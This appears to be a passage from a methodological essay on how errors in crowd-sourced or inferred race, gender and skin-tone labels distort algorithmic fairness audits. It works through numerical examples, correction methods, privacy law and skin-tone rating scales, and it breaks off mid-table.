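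Rechecking only the mismatches also makes the labels easier for software to reproduce. When a face was ambiguous and the researchers accepted the program's answer, the labels moved closer to the program's rules. A later program might then score higher on FairFace without being any better at predicting how people identify.

### What auditors should publish

If an auditor publishes only consensus labels and one overall kappa, readers cannot repeat any of these checks. The database that Edgar and colleagues built is a better model because it records every observer's judgement, with the date and the clues the observer relied on, and the observers' own racial identification. Researchers can limit a study to patients on whom all observers agreed, or examine why observers disagreed about the others.

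The most useful addition to a crowd-labelled audit is a file with one row per answer, giving a random ID for the person pictured, a random ID for the worker, and the label. Readers could then see whether the votes on 250 sellers labelled Black were nearly all unanimous or mostly two to one. The worker IDs matter because a few people often give most of the answers. In the orthodontic study, one observer made 1,096 of the judgements in the main analysis and another made 16. Leaving out names and pictures should reduce the distress that Yang and colleagues feared mistaken labels could cause, provided nothing else in the file identifies the person pictured.

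The auditor should also report the workers' countries, races, genders and ages, how she recruited them, exactly what they were shown, and which answers they could give. She should report kappa for each category, as in the orthodontic study, because an overall figure can hide poor agreement about a small group.

Finally, she should report how many people she discarded, at which step, and why. She should include the workers' votes on them in the file with everyone else's. She usually also knows how the system treated them, since a seller's search ranking is on record whether or not the workers could agree on a race. If she published the share of discarded sellers who reached the first page, readers could see whether they fared differently from the sellers she kept.

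## How labelling errors change the result of an audit

Majority voting leaves many wrong labels in place, especially for Latino and multiracial people. The fourth premise is that these errors don't change the auditor's conclusion. With two groups, errors unrelated to the outcome she is measuring only make the gap between them look smaller, so a gap that still shows up with crowd labels must be real and is probably larger than it looks. If the errors are related to the outcome, the same workers making the same number of mistakes can make the gap look smaller or larger than it is.

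### Errors unrelated to the outcome

Suppose the freelance site has 10,000 sellers, of whom 900 identify with group A and 9,100 with group B. In a given month, 70% of A sellers and 80% of B sellers find work, so the true gap is 10 points. Crowd workers label the sellers with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.94 for group A, close to the rates at which Feliciano's students told Latino daters from White ones:

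| | Identifies as A | Identifies as B | Total | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 720 | 546 | 1,266 | 57% |
| Labelled B | 180 | 8,554 | 8,734 | 98% |

Suppose also that within each self-identified group, mislabelled sellers find work as often as correctly labelled ones. Of the sellers labelled A, 57% belong to group A and find work at its rate of 70%, while the other 43% belong to group B and find work at its rate of 80%. Overall, 74.3% of the sellers labelled A find work, compared with 79.8% of those labelled B, so the auditor sees a gap of 5.5 points.

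The same reasoning works for any two groups. Let *a* and *b* be the true success rates of A and B, and let PPV(A) and PPV(B) be the positive predictive values of the two labels:

rate among those labelled A = PPV(A) × *a* + (1 − PPV(A)) × *b*

rate among those labelled B = (1 − PPV(B)) × *a* + PPV(B) × *b*

Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

observed gap = (PPV(A) + PPV(B) − 1) × (*b* − *a*)

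In the example, the multiplier is 0.569 + 0.979 − 1, or 0.548, which reduces 10 points to 5.5. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar identity to train fair classifiers on unreliable group labels. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (2023) gives the same multiplier as 1 minus the sum of the shares of people wrongly included in each labelled group.

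If workers label people at random, the two predictive values add up to 1 and the measured gap disappears. As long as the labels are better than random, errors of this kind can hide a gap between two groups but can't create or reverse one.

The multiplier also depends on the size of the groups. These are the results for the same workers on sites with different mixes of sellers:

| Group A's share of sellers | PPV(A) | PPV(B) | A 10-point gap appears as |
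|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 82% | 7.5 points |
| 9% | 57% | 98% | 5.5 points |
| 1% | 12% | 99.8% | 1.2 points |

An auditor could easily miss a gap that has shrunk this much. If she had only 1,000 sellers, with 9% in group A, a 10-point gap measured from the sellers' own answers would just reach statistical significance (p = 0.046). With crowd labels, the expected gap would be 5.5 points, which would not be significant (p = 0.18).

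Labelling errors can also shrink an observed gap below the largest gap an audit allows. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that auditors often need to know whether a gap is too large to accept, rather than whether it is exactly zero. If the limit for the freelance site were 8 points, the site would pass an audit based on crowd labels even though its true gap is 10. If the formula's assumptions hold, the auditor could correct for this by multiplying the limit by 0.548 too, and fail any site with an observed gap above 4.4 points.

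With three or more groups, errors unrelated to the outcome can create a gap where none exists. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that the result for each labelled group is a weighted average of the results for the groups its members actually belong to. Suppose White and Latino sellers both find work 80% of the time and Black sellers 70%. If one in ten sellers labelled Latino identifies as Black, and every seller labelled White identifies as White, the audit will show Latino sellers one percentage point behind White sellers.

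### When clients respond to appearance

The formula fails if clients choose sellers by their photographs. Suppose that, regardless of how sellers identify, 70% of those who look like members of group A find work, compared with 80% of the others. If crowd workers perceive each seller's group the same way clients do, an audit based on crowd labels will show a gap of exactly 10 percentage points.

An audit based on the sellers' own answers shows a smaller gap, 7.4 points. Of the 900 sellers who identify with group A, 180 look like members of group B and find work 80% of the time, which raises group A's average to 72.0%. The 546 group B sellers who look like members of group A lower group B's average to 79.4%.

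Both figures are correct. The 10-point gap measures how differently clients treat people based on how they look, and the 7.4-point gap measures the difference in outcomes between the two communities. An auditor who reported the crowd-label figure as the community's disadvantage would overstate it by about a third, whereas in the previous example the same labels understated it by nearly half. Whether the labels overstate or understate the disadvantage depends on how the disparity arises, which the auditor often doesn't know at the start.

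The 10-point figure also depends on workers and clients agreeing about each seller. If clients were no more likely to misread the sellers whom workers misread than any others, the crowd labels would show only 4.1 points. The same uncertainty applies to Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, because it uses outside labellers' perceptions in place of hosts'.

Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Observers lean towards "Black" when they see low-status clothes, and clients may prefer well-dressed sellers whatever their race. Suppose workers tend to label successful A sellers as B and unsuccessful B sellers as A. To keep the true rates at 70% and 80%, let the 180 mislabelled A sellers find work 90% of the time and the other 720 find it 65% of the time. Let the 546 mislabelled B sellers find work 60% of the time, which leaves about 81% for the rest of group B. The crowd labels then show a gap of 18.6 points:

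| What success depends on | Gap by self-identification | Gap by crowd label |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identified group only | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| Appearance, which workers and clients judge alike | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| Appearance, with unrelated mistakes by workers and clients | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Self-identified group, plus clues that also mislead workers | 10.0 | 18.6 |

The workers label about 93% of sellers correctly in every row, with the same sensitivity and specificity. An auditor who knew their confusion matrix exactly still could not determine from it which row describes her audit.

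### Cause of death and recorded race

Labelling error that is related to the outcome is called differential misclassification. Noymer, Penner and Saperstein (2011), in *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates*, found it in official US records. They used a 1993 survey that sampled death certificates and asked someone who knew each dead person, usually the next of kin, about that person's race. Excluding certificates with no race recorded left 22,794 deaths.

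The race on the death certificate differed from the race given by next of kin in only 1.1% of cases, but the differences were related to the cause of death. Among people whose next of kin gave the same race, those who had died of cirrhosis or another chronic liver disease had 2.9 times the odds of being recorded as American Indian on the certificate, and homicide victims had 2.4 times the odds of being recorded as Black. Each cause of death was in fact more common in the corresponding group, and Noymer and colleagues suggest that the people who fill in certificates rely on such stereotypes when they are unsure.

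Other differences among the dead don't seem to explain the pattern. When Noymer and colleagues also adjusted for age, education, occupation, income, region and other details, the figures rose to 3.5 for cirrhosis and 4.4 for homicide.

These ratios have only a small effect on the statistics. Multiplying the odds by 2.9 would raise a 1% chance of being recorded as American Indian to 2.8%. Noymer and colleagues estimate that next of kin would have classified differently 204 (1.6%) of the 12,937 homicide victims recorded as Black in the 1993 statistics. Official statistics put the Black homicide rate at 6.6 times the White rate, so errors on this scale can explain very little of the difference.

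The comparison with crowd workers is imperfect. The survey had no record of how the dead identified themselves, and Noymer and colleagues don't treat the next of kin's answer as the true one. People filling in a death certificate may also know the cause of death, whereas crowd workers normally can't see whether a seller found work. But they can see clothes, surroundings and sometimes a profile text, all of which may be related to success.

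People who fill in death certificates may also judge race by skin colour, hair, clothing or tattoos, according to *Challenges with misclassification of American Indian/Alaska Native race and Hispanic ethnicity*, a study of deaths at work in North Carolina. Local funeral directors implied that they record someone as American Indian only if they see an obvious sign of tribal membership.

Death rates by race can also be wrong because the race labels for deaths and for the population come from different sources. According to *The Contributions of Selected Diseases to Disparities in Death Rates*, officials often record a dead person's race by observation or from next of kin, while the population count relies on what people tell the census. The resulting error is small for Black and White people but may be substantial for American Indians.

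An auditor makes the same mistake if she compares the share of sellers labelled A with census figures. In the example, 9% of sellers identify with group A, but workers label 12.7% as A. If 9% of the local population also identified with group A, the site would seem to have 41% more A sellers than expected, even though its true share matched the population's.

### When workers also supply the right answer

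In an audit of software that guesses gender or age, the crowd workers' label also serves as the correct answer. Wherever the workers were wrong, the audit would count a correct guess as an error, and a program that matched every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100%.

Suppose an auditor tests a program on 1,000 Black women and it classifies 100 of them as men, a true error rate of 10%. Workers have mislabelled 40 of the women as men. If those 40 are among the 100 the program got wrong, the auditor counts them as correctly classified men and finds 60 errors among the 960 people labelled women, an error rate of 6.3%. If the program classified all 40 correctly, the auditor finds 100 errors among the 960, a rate of 10.4%, and also wrongly counts 40 errors on men.

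The program's mistakes are likely to overlap with the workers' if it learned from crowd labels or relies on the same facial features as people. The audit would then miss more errors for the groups workers most often misread. The effect should be small for cisgender adults in clear photographs, since observers judge their gender correctly about 99% of the time. It could be very large for transgender women, whom workers and software may misread for the same reasons.

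Labelling errors distort age audits for nearly everyone over 60. If workers underestimate the ages of a group of old people by five years, a program that makes the same error gets a perfect score, while one that estimates their ages correctly appears to overestimate them by five years.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of gender classifiers, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. It used better information than the photographs alone to label gender, adding each politician's name and titles such as "Mr" or "Ms". Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled skin type on a six-point scale used by dermatologists, and a dermatologist decided the final labels.

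The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Label errors can't plausibly explain this gap, because about a third of the darker-skinned women would have to have been given the wrong gender label despite the evidence of their names and titles. The results describe products from 2018. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would remove gender and age estimates from its face-analysis service.

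Names and titles don't reveal every politician's gender identity, and Buolamwini and Gebru used only two gender categories. But a parliamentarian's title, unlike a crowd worker's guess from the same photograph, is at least partly independent of the features that the software analyses.

### What happens with inferred groups

Lenders and insurers usually infer race from names and addresses instead of photographs. Researchers have tested this practice on datasets that include self-reported race, so they could measure how labelling errors change the apparent gap between racial groups.

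*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) begins with an imaginary bank. Of the 100 people in a rich neighbourhood, 70 belong to an advantaged group and 30 to a disadvantaged one. In a poor neighbourhood the numbers are reversed. The bank approves every applicant from the rich neighbourhood and nobody from the poor one, so it approves 70% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group finds approval rates of 100% and 0% for the two groups, a gap of 100 points.

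In a second version, the bank prefers the disadvantaged applicants within each neighbourhood but still approves more people from the rich one. The true gap is 10 points, but the auditor measures 46 using her labels. In both versions, she mistakenly counts successful people from the disadvantaged group as advantaged, and unsuccessful people from the advantaged group as disadvantaged.

The researchers then analysed about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, inferring each applicant's race from the racial makeup of their census tract. Assigning a single race whenever its probability passed a threshold overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% discarded more doubtful cases, increasing the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%, but it made the overstatement larger.

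Chen and colleagues also tried splitting each applicant across the groups in proportion to the probabilities. An applicant with a 70% chance of being White and a 30% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a White applicant and 0.3 of a Black one. This method understated the gaps because it gives Black and White neighbours the same weights, so it misses any difference in how the bank treats them.

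An auditor with crowd labels might similarly count a seller with two votes out of three for "Black" as two thirds of a Black seller. That would keep information that a majority vote discards, but it wouldn't correct mistakes that all the workers share.

Race inferred from surname and address can also understate a gap. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that a standard method of this kind made large errors about Black Americans and reduced the measured racial gap in small-business loan approvals by 43%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) gives the rounded gaps as 2.3 percentage points when race was judged from images and 1.4 with the standard method. The benchmark was therefore itself a form of perceived race.

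Xin and colleagues separated the two kinds of distortion in one dataset. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, and gave each the average car insurance premium for people of the same age group and gender in the same postal area. They then inferred everyone's race from name and address. These are the differences between Black and White voters in monthly premiums:

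| How the researchers calculated the gap | Gap |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | $2.66 |
| Inferred race, if errors were unrelated to premiums | $1.71 |
| Inferred race, with actual premiums | $3.42 |

The two-group formula predicts a gap of $1.60, which is close to the middle figure. The positive predictive values were 73.9% for "Black" and 86.1% for "White", which gives a multiplier of 0.60. The rest of the difference comes from Asian, Hispanic and other voters who were labelled "Black" or "White".

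Inferred race instead made the gap larger, because the errors depended on where people lived. The method was more likely to label people "Black" in areas with many Black residents, where premiums also tended to be higher. White voters whom it mislabelled as Black therefore tended to have higher premiums than other White voters. After adjusting for age, gender, and each area's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with inferred race ($2.27) than with self-reported race ($1.74).

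The design probably made this effect unusually strong, since only postal area, age and gender could affect a voter's assigned premium. Photographs don't contain addresses, so crowd labels may be less closely related to outcomes. Still, an auditor who relied on the formula alone would have concluded that the true premium gap was larger than $3.42, when it was smaller.

Turning probabilities into single labels can also distort some comparisons more than others. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) tested this on 30,162 people in the Adult census data by treating their recorded race as unknown and estimating income gaps among four racial groups. The best-supported comparison had about 31 times as much variation available for estimating the gap as the worst-supported one. A single correction for label noise could therefore be reasonable for one pair of groups and badly wrong for another.

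### Rankings that use inferred groups

After an audit, a company may use the same labels to change its system, and errors in the labels then affect people directly. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested an algorithm that LinkedIn developed for its job candidate searches. The algorithm reorders a list so that each group's share of the top places matches its share of the whole list.

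They used rankings of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 company founders and 1,115 equestrians. With the reference labels, the algorithm made the rankings much more even. When software inferred race and gender from names or faces instead, the result was often far less fair, and one program's labels made the chess ranking less fair than the original.

That program had mistaken 15 White men and two Asian men for Hispanic men. The algorithm counted these 17 men towards the Hispanic share of the top places, so it did less to move up actual Hispanic men, who ended up with a smaller share of those places than in the original ranking. Among the equestrians, too, the "fair" ranking put Hispanic men at a disadvantage they had not had before.

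The reference labels for race, which Ghosh and colleagues call "perceived" race, were majority votes by three Mechanical Turk workers. The experiment therefore measures how far the software departed from crowd workers' judgements. If the workers made mistakes that the software shared, the experiment would overstate how fair the re-rankings were to people who identify with these groups. The five inference programs date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer errors. With any program, though, mislabelled people take up places meant for others.

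### Correcting the gap with a validated sample

The most direct remedy is to ask some of the people labelled how they identify. In the example with 10,000 sellers, the auditor could ask 500 sellers drawn at random from those labelled A and 500 from those labelled B. If all of them answered, she would find predictive values of roughly 57% and 98%. She could then divide the observed gap of 5.5 points by 0.548 to recover the true gap of 10 points.

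The corrected estimate is right on average but imprecise. Because she also divides the margin of error by 0.548, the corrected gap would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15 points. She could narrow the interval by adding more sellers to the audit, but asking more of the existing sellers how they identify would help only a little.

*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) proposes a related method that estimates each group's share among people with good outcomes and among people with bad ones, without deciding which group each person belongs to. In the simplest version, the auditor takes the share of people labelled A, subtracts the share expected from false labels alone, and divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Of the 7,910 sellers who found work in the first example, workers labelled 11.9% as A. The corrected share is (0.119 − 0.06) /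 0.74, or 8.0%, which is 630 sellers, or 70% of group A.

Both calculations assume that labelling errors are unrelated to success, which is false if clients respond to appearance. In that case, the observed gap is 10 points, and correcting it by dividing by 0.548 gives 18.2. The true gap is 10 points by appearance and 7.4 by self-identification, so the correction makes the audit much less accurate.

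The auditor can test this assumption by checking whether the sellers in her sample found work. If A sellers labelled B find work more often than A sellers labelled A, the errors are related to the outcome, and she can estimate the gap from the success rates in all four cells of the table instead. But only about 10 of the 500 sellers in the "labelled B" sample would identify with group A, far too few for a reliable success rate. Sellers who answer the survey may also differ from those who ignore it, for instance if those who have done badly on the site no longer read its messages.

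Random changes to the labels are a less convincing remedy. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, audited two sets of face images, using software to label gender, age and skin type. To allow for the software's errors, they changed some of its labels at random, in proportion to its error rate, before testing whether women and men differed in age or skin type. This changed 88 of 126 results, and in 84 of those the new result was more lenient.

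This makes false alarms less likely, as Lafargue and colleagues intended. However, random errors have already mixed the groups and shrunk the differences between them, so mixing them further usually makes real differences even harder to find. They acknowledge that their method tends to find no difference. They also measured the software's accuracy on gender and skin type against the majority vote of three non-expert annotators, so the method can't allow for mistakes that the annotators shared.

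### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An auditor who can't test how labelling errors relate to outcomes can still work out the range of possible gaps between groups. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) considers an auditor with two datasets that she can't join person by person. One contains outcomes and clues to group membership, such as surnames, and the other contains the same clues and people's actual groups. The paper proves that she generally can't calculate the gap exactly, however much data she collects, but that she can calculate the largest and smallest gaps consistent with both datasets.

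The crowd label can serve as the clue. In the first example, 941 of the 1,266 sellers labelled A found work. Suppose the auditor knows from a validation survey that 720 of the 1,266 identify with group A and 546 with group B, but can't link the survey answers to who found work. In the worst case for group A, all 546 group B sellers found work, so only 395 of the 720 group A sellers did, and none of the 180 group A sellers labelled B did. Group A's success rate would then be 44%, and group B's would be 83%. In the best case for group A, all 900 of its sellers found work, and group B's rate would be 77%.

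The true gap could therefore be anything from 39 points against group A to 23 points in its favour. The gap measured with crowd labels is 5.5 points, but without further assumptions the labels don't establish which group does better.

More accurate labels greatly narrow the range of possible gaps. Suppose a site has 5,000 women and 5,000 men, workers label 99% of each correctly, and women find work 70% of the time and men 80%. The same calculation then puts the gap between 7.8 and 11.8 points, however the errors relate to success. An audit of gender among cisgender adults with clear photographs can therefore support a firm conclusion in conditions where an audit of Latino sellers can't.

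Kallus and colleagues tried their method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using the applicant's county, income or both to predict race. The ranges were wide. All of them contained the gap based on self-reported race, but they also included zero, so the auditor could not have shown that a gap existed. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and the ranges were narrow.

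These bounds allow for extreme cases that may be very unlikely. Sensitivity analysis instead asks how strong the relation between errors and success would have to be to change the conclusion. Let *d* be the number of percentage points by which sellers labelled B do better than sellers labelled A who identify with the same group. If *d* is the same in both groups and the crowd labels show 5.5 points, the error rates in the example give:

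gap by self-identification = 10 − 1.08 × *d*

| *d* | Gap by self-identification |
|---|---|
| −5 | 15.4 points |
| 0 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 4.6 points |
| 9.2 | 0 points |

The basic formula assumes *d* = 0. If success depends on appearance alone, *d* equals the observed gap of 5.5 points, and the gap by self-identification is 4.1 points. The auditor could report that A sellers do worse unless looking like a member of group B gives sellers an advantage of more than about 9 points over others who identify with the same group. Readers can then judge whether an advantage that large is plausible on a site where clients see photographs before they choose.

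She should also show how much the result varies for ordinary reasons, such as which sellers are in the sample. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) warns that without such a baseline, readers can't tell whether an audit's recommendation changed because of missing labels or because of normal variation. If the gap moves by 3 points whenever she draws a new sample of sellers, a 2-point change after correcting the labels is little evidence that the labels mattered.

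## Self-reports, skin-tone scales and machine labels as alternatives

An auditor who doesn't trust her crowd labels can replace them instead of correcting them. She can ask people about themselves, have raters judge skin tone instead of race, or let a program assign the categories. Each replacement measures something different:

| Replacement | What it measures | Main sources of error | Cost | Who is covered |
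|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Identity, or age from a birth date | False answers, people who don't reply | From a survey message to hundreds of dollars a person | People who agree to answer |
| Skin-tone ratings | Skin colour as it appears in a picture | Lighting, the raters' own backgrounds | Up to about ten ratings per picture | Anyone whose skin is visible |
| Machine labels | Usually, how observers would see the person | Mistakes in the labels the program learned from | Very little per picture | Almost everyone pictured |

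### Casual Conversations and FHIBE

Meta and Sony have built datasets in which people describe themselves, so that developers can test image software without guessing the traits of the people pictured. For the first version of Casual Conversations, Meta paid 3,011 adults in five US cities to talk on camera. They agreed to the use of their likeness and gave their own age and gender (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*). Only 0.1%, about three people, chose "other" as their gender, which is too few to measure how software treats nonbinary people.

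The second version has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Vietnam, the Philippines and the United States. Participants could give their age, gender, language, disability, location, physical attributes and adornments (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023, *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset*). Every field was optional, and participants can withdraw their data at any time.

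Neither version records race. Hazirbas and colleagues expected raters to misjudge ethnicity, so they had them judge skin tone instead, and didn't ask the participants. An auditor can therefore use the videos to check software against self-reported age and gender, but not self-identified race.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony's FHIBE, a dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people pictured reported their own age, pronouns, nationality, ancestry, skin tone, and hair and eye colour, among other things. They all signed a consent form designed to comply with EU privacy law, and anyone who withdraws keeps the payment.

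Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns because people are more likely to share them publicly than their gender identity, and for ancestry because racial categories differ between countries. Both choices are sensible for a worldwide dataset, but an auditor of a US site needs different information. For example, a woman from São Paulo who gives her ancestry as African and European might call herself *parda* in Brazil and Latina in the United States.

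### Errors and costs of self-reports

A person's own answer is the standard for judging identity, so it can't be wrong in the way a stranger's guess can. But people can still give false answers or send in photographs of someone else. Sony accepted people's answers about age and pronouns because it could not check them, according to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025).

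Xiang and colleagues at Sony removed 3,848 images because they suspected that someone other than the person pictured had submitted them. They then searched online for pictures of 400 of the remaining people, found pictures of 14 (3.5%), and removed those people too. The excluded images were more likely to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people with European, American or Oceanian ancestry. Vendors had paid more for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, which may have encouraged fraudulent submissions for those groups. False self-reports, like crowd workers' mistakes, can therefore be more common in some groups than in others.

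The project was also expensive. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more. That comes to roughly $74 for each published image, or $383 for each person, not counting the time of 25 staff. By comparison, crowd workers labelling faces have charged 1.2 cents an answer.

Even at that price, FHIBE has few images of many groups. When Xiang and colleagues divided people by age group, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone, they got 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. Software also tended to perform better on FHIBE than on pictures from the web, where people are more often off-centre or partly hidden. An audit using only FHIBE would probably underestimate how often software fails on ordinary photographs.

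### Why volunteers can't stand in for users

The freelance site has never ranked the people in FHIBE, so their self-reports can't supply the group labels for an audit of its search engine. The auditor could at most use them to estimate how often her crowd workers mislabel people, and those error rates might not apply to the site, because about 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa and only 6% from North America. Volunteers also submit pictures that meet a photographer's specification, while sellers choose pictures that attract clients.

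Recruiting volunteers from among a product's users solves only part of the problem. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), researchers paid people on Clickworker, a crowdsourcing service, for their ChatGPT histories. The participants were 77.2% male in India and 55.3% female in Brazil. The researchers think these figures reflect both who uses ChatGPT in each country and who works on Clickworker, and they warn that their sample isn't representative.

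Sony's terms of use prohibit anyone from inferring the race, ethnicity or gender of the people in FHIBE, which presumably covers asking crowd workers to guess. The restriction protects the participants, but it also prevents researchers from checking such guesses against the participants' own answers.

### Surveying a sample of users

A better check is to survey the people the audit is about. For example, the freelance site could let the auditor ask 1,000 randomly chosen sellers for their gender, year of birth and race. Workers who haven't seen the answers would label the same sellers from their profile pictures.

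If all 1,000 sellers reply, 100 identify as Latino and workers recognise 80 of those, the workers' sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. If only a fifth of each group reply, there are 20 Latino sellers, and the estimate may still be 80%, but the interval widens to about 58% to 92%.

Uneven response rates are a more serious problem, because a larger survey doesn't fix them. Suppose half of the 80 Latino sellers whom workers recognise as Latino reply, but only a quarter of the 20 whom workers take for White. The auditor hears from 40 and 5, and calculates a sensitivity of 89% instead of 80%.

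She knows something about the sellers who didn't reply, since workers can label their pictures and the site has their search rankings. If all sellers labelled White were half as likely to reply, she could give double weight to the replies she did get from them and get back to 80%. But if only the Latino sellers among those labelled White were reluctant, her records wouldn't show it. She can reduce the risk by paying for replies, sending reminders and keeping the survey short.

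The auditor can use the results to correct the gap she measured for all sellers if she also checks whether the labelling errors are related to success. Reading profiles for self-descriptions would be cheaper than a survey, but few users state their race in them. To audit how clients react to photographs, she should instead survey clients about what race they perceive.

### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, so a voluntary survey can be lawful. Age and gender are not specially protected, but the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply to them.

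The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition also covers information from which someone can infer a protected fact. Crowd workers' guesses about the race of identifiable sellers therefore probably need an exception too, and the sellers haven't given consent.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, added a narrow exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They could process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They had to limit access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The exception was little help to outside auditors, who don't develop the systems and couldn't receive the data.

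In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The Council gave final approval to amendments to the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Anyone planning to use the exception for a bias test should check the amended text to see who qualifies and how strictly they must show that they need the data.

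### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

Some auditors avoid racial categories by grouping people by skin tone. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the older of the two common scales to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. It runs from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. Raters can't see from a photograph whether someone burns, so they judge colour, which the scale wasn't designed to measure.

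Fitzpatrick's scale originally had four types, and he later added two for darker skin. Hazirbas and colleagues point out that three of the six types still cover white skin, while two cover brown skin and only one covers black skin. They used the scale anyway, with eight raters per person. An unsure rater's vote counted as half, and the type with the highest total became the label.

The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a ten-shade scale to cover darker skin in more detail. Raters compare the person with colour swatches and choose the closest. Measuring the colour of the pixels directly gives a result that depends heavily on the lighting, whereas a rater can tell that a room is dim and allow for it.

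### Annotators from five regions

Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, tested whether people can use Monk's scale consistently. They photographed 19 people whose skin tones together covered all ten shades, in good and bad light. They took all the pictures of each person within four hours so that tanning would not affect the results. Monk chose the picture that best represented each person's skin and approved its rating.

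Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States rated the pictures first. The two groups matched Monk's ratings about equally well but sometimes differed from each other. For one of the 19 people, the Indian photographers mostly chose shades 3 to 5 and the Americans shades 5 to 7.

Schumann and colleagues then collected ratings from trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, with five from each country for every image. Annotators within each country agreed closely, with intraclass correlations between 0.86 and 0.94, on a measure of agreement for numerical ratings where 1 is perfect. Ratings differed significantly between countries, but the median of all the ratings was within one shade of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people.

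An error of one shade can still matter in an audit. If the auditor counts shades 1 to 5 as lighter and 6 to 10 as darker, rating a 5 as a 6 puts someone in the wrong group. The correlations are also high partly because the people rated varied widely in skin tone, and raters easily tell very light skin from very dark. But agreement was about as high on 86,809 faces from Open Images, where most people had lighter skin, so that variety doesn't fully explain the result.

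To decide how many annotators an image needs, Schumann and colleagues used the Spearman-Brown formula. If *r* is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The lowest *r* for any country in poor light was 0.82. At that value, the formula gives a reliability of 0.90 for two raters, 0.96 for five and 0.98 for ten. Like majority voting, the formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so ten raters could still agree closely on the wrong shade if a shadow misled them all.

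Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two annotators from each of at least five regions, particularly for difficult images. They also suggest that an auditor who knows where people will use a system might hire annotators from that region. This approach suits an audit of how clients react to sellers.

### Raters' backgrounds and FACET's method

Besides nationality, raters' race, gender, immigration status and contact with other racial groups affect the skin tones they choose, and a more detailed scale doesn't remove these differences. Schumann and colleagues cite evidence that ratings also depend on the rater's political affiliation and on what race the rater believes the person to be, even though skin-tone scales are meant to avoid beliefs about race.

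Meta's FACET dataset keeps raters' disagreement about skin tone instead of reducing their ratings to one number. It has about 50,000 people in 32,000 images, labelled by trained annotators in the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) had three annotators rate each person on Monk's scale by choosing at least two neighbouring shades. If one chooses 4 and 5 and the others both choose 5 and 6, the dataset records one vote for shade 4, three for shade 5 and two for shade 6.

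Letting one person count towards several shades gives a realistic picture of how uncertain the ratings are, but it makes neighbouring shades hard to compare. The results for shades 5 and 6, for example, come partly from the same people and will tend to look alike. Comparing the lightest shades with the darkest avoids most of this overlap. Coverage is also incomplete, since about 37% of people have at least one "unknown" entry for skin tone, though some of them may also have a shade from another annotator.

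### Why skin tone can't replace race

Gustafson and colleagues warn against using skin tone as a substitute for race. Suppose the freelance site's search engine ranks Black sellers lower whatever their complexion, and treats everyone else alike. With invented numbers:

| Sellers | Number | On the first page | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, darker skin | 140 | 28 | 20% |
| Black, lighter skin | 60 | 12 | 20% |
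| South Asian, darker skin | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| All others, lighter skin | 740 | 222 | 30% |

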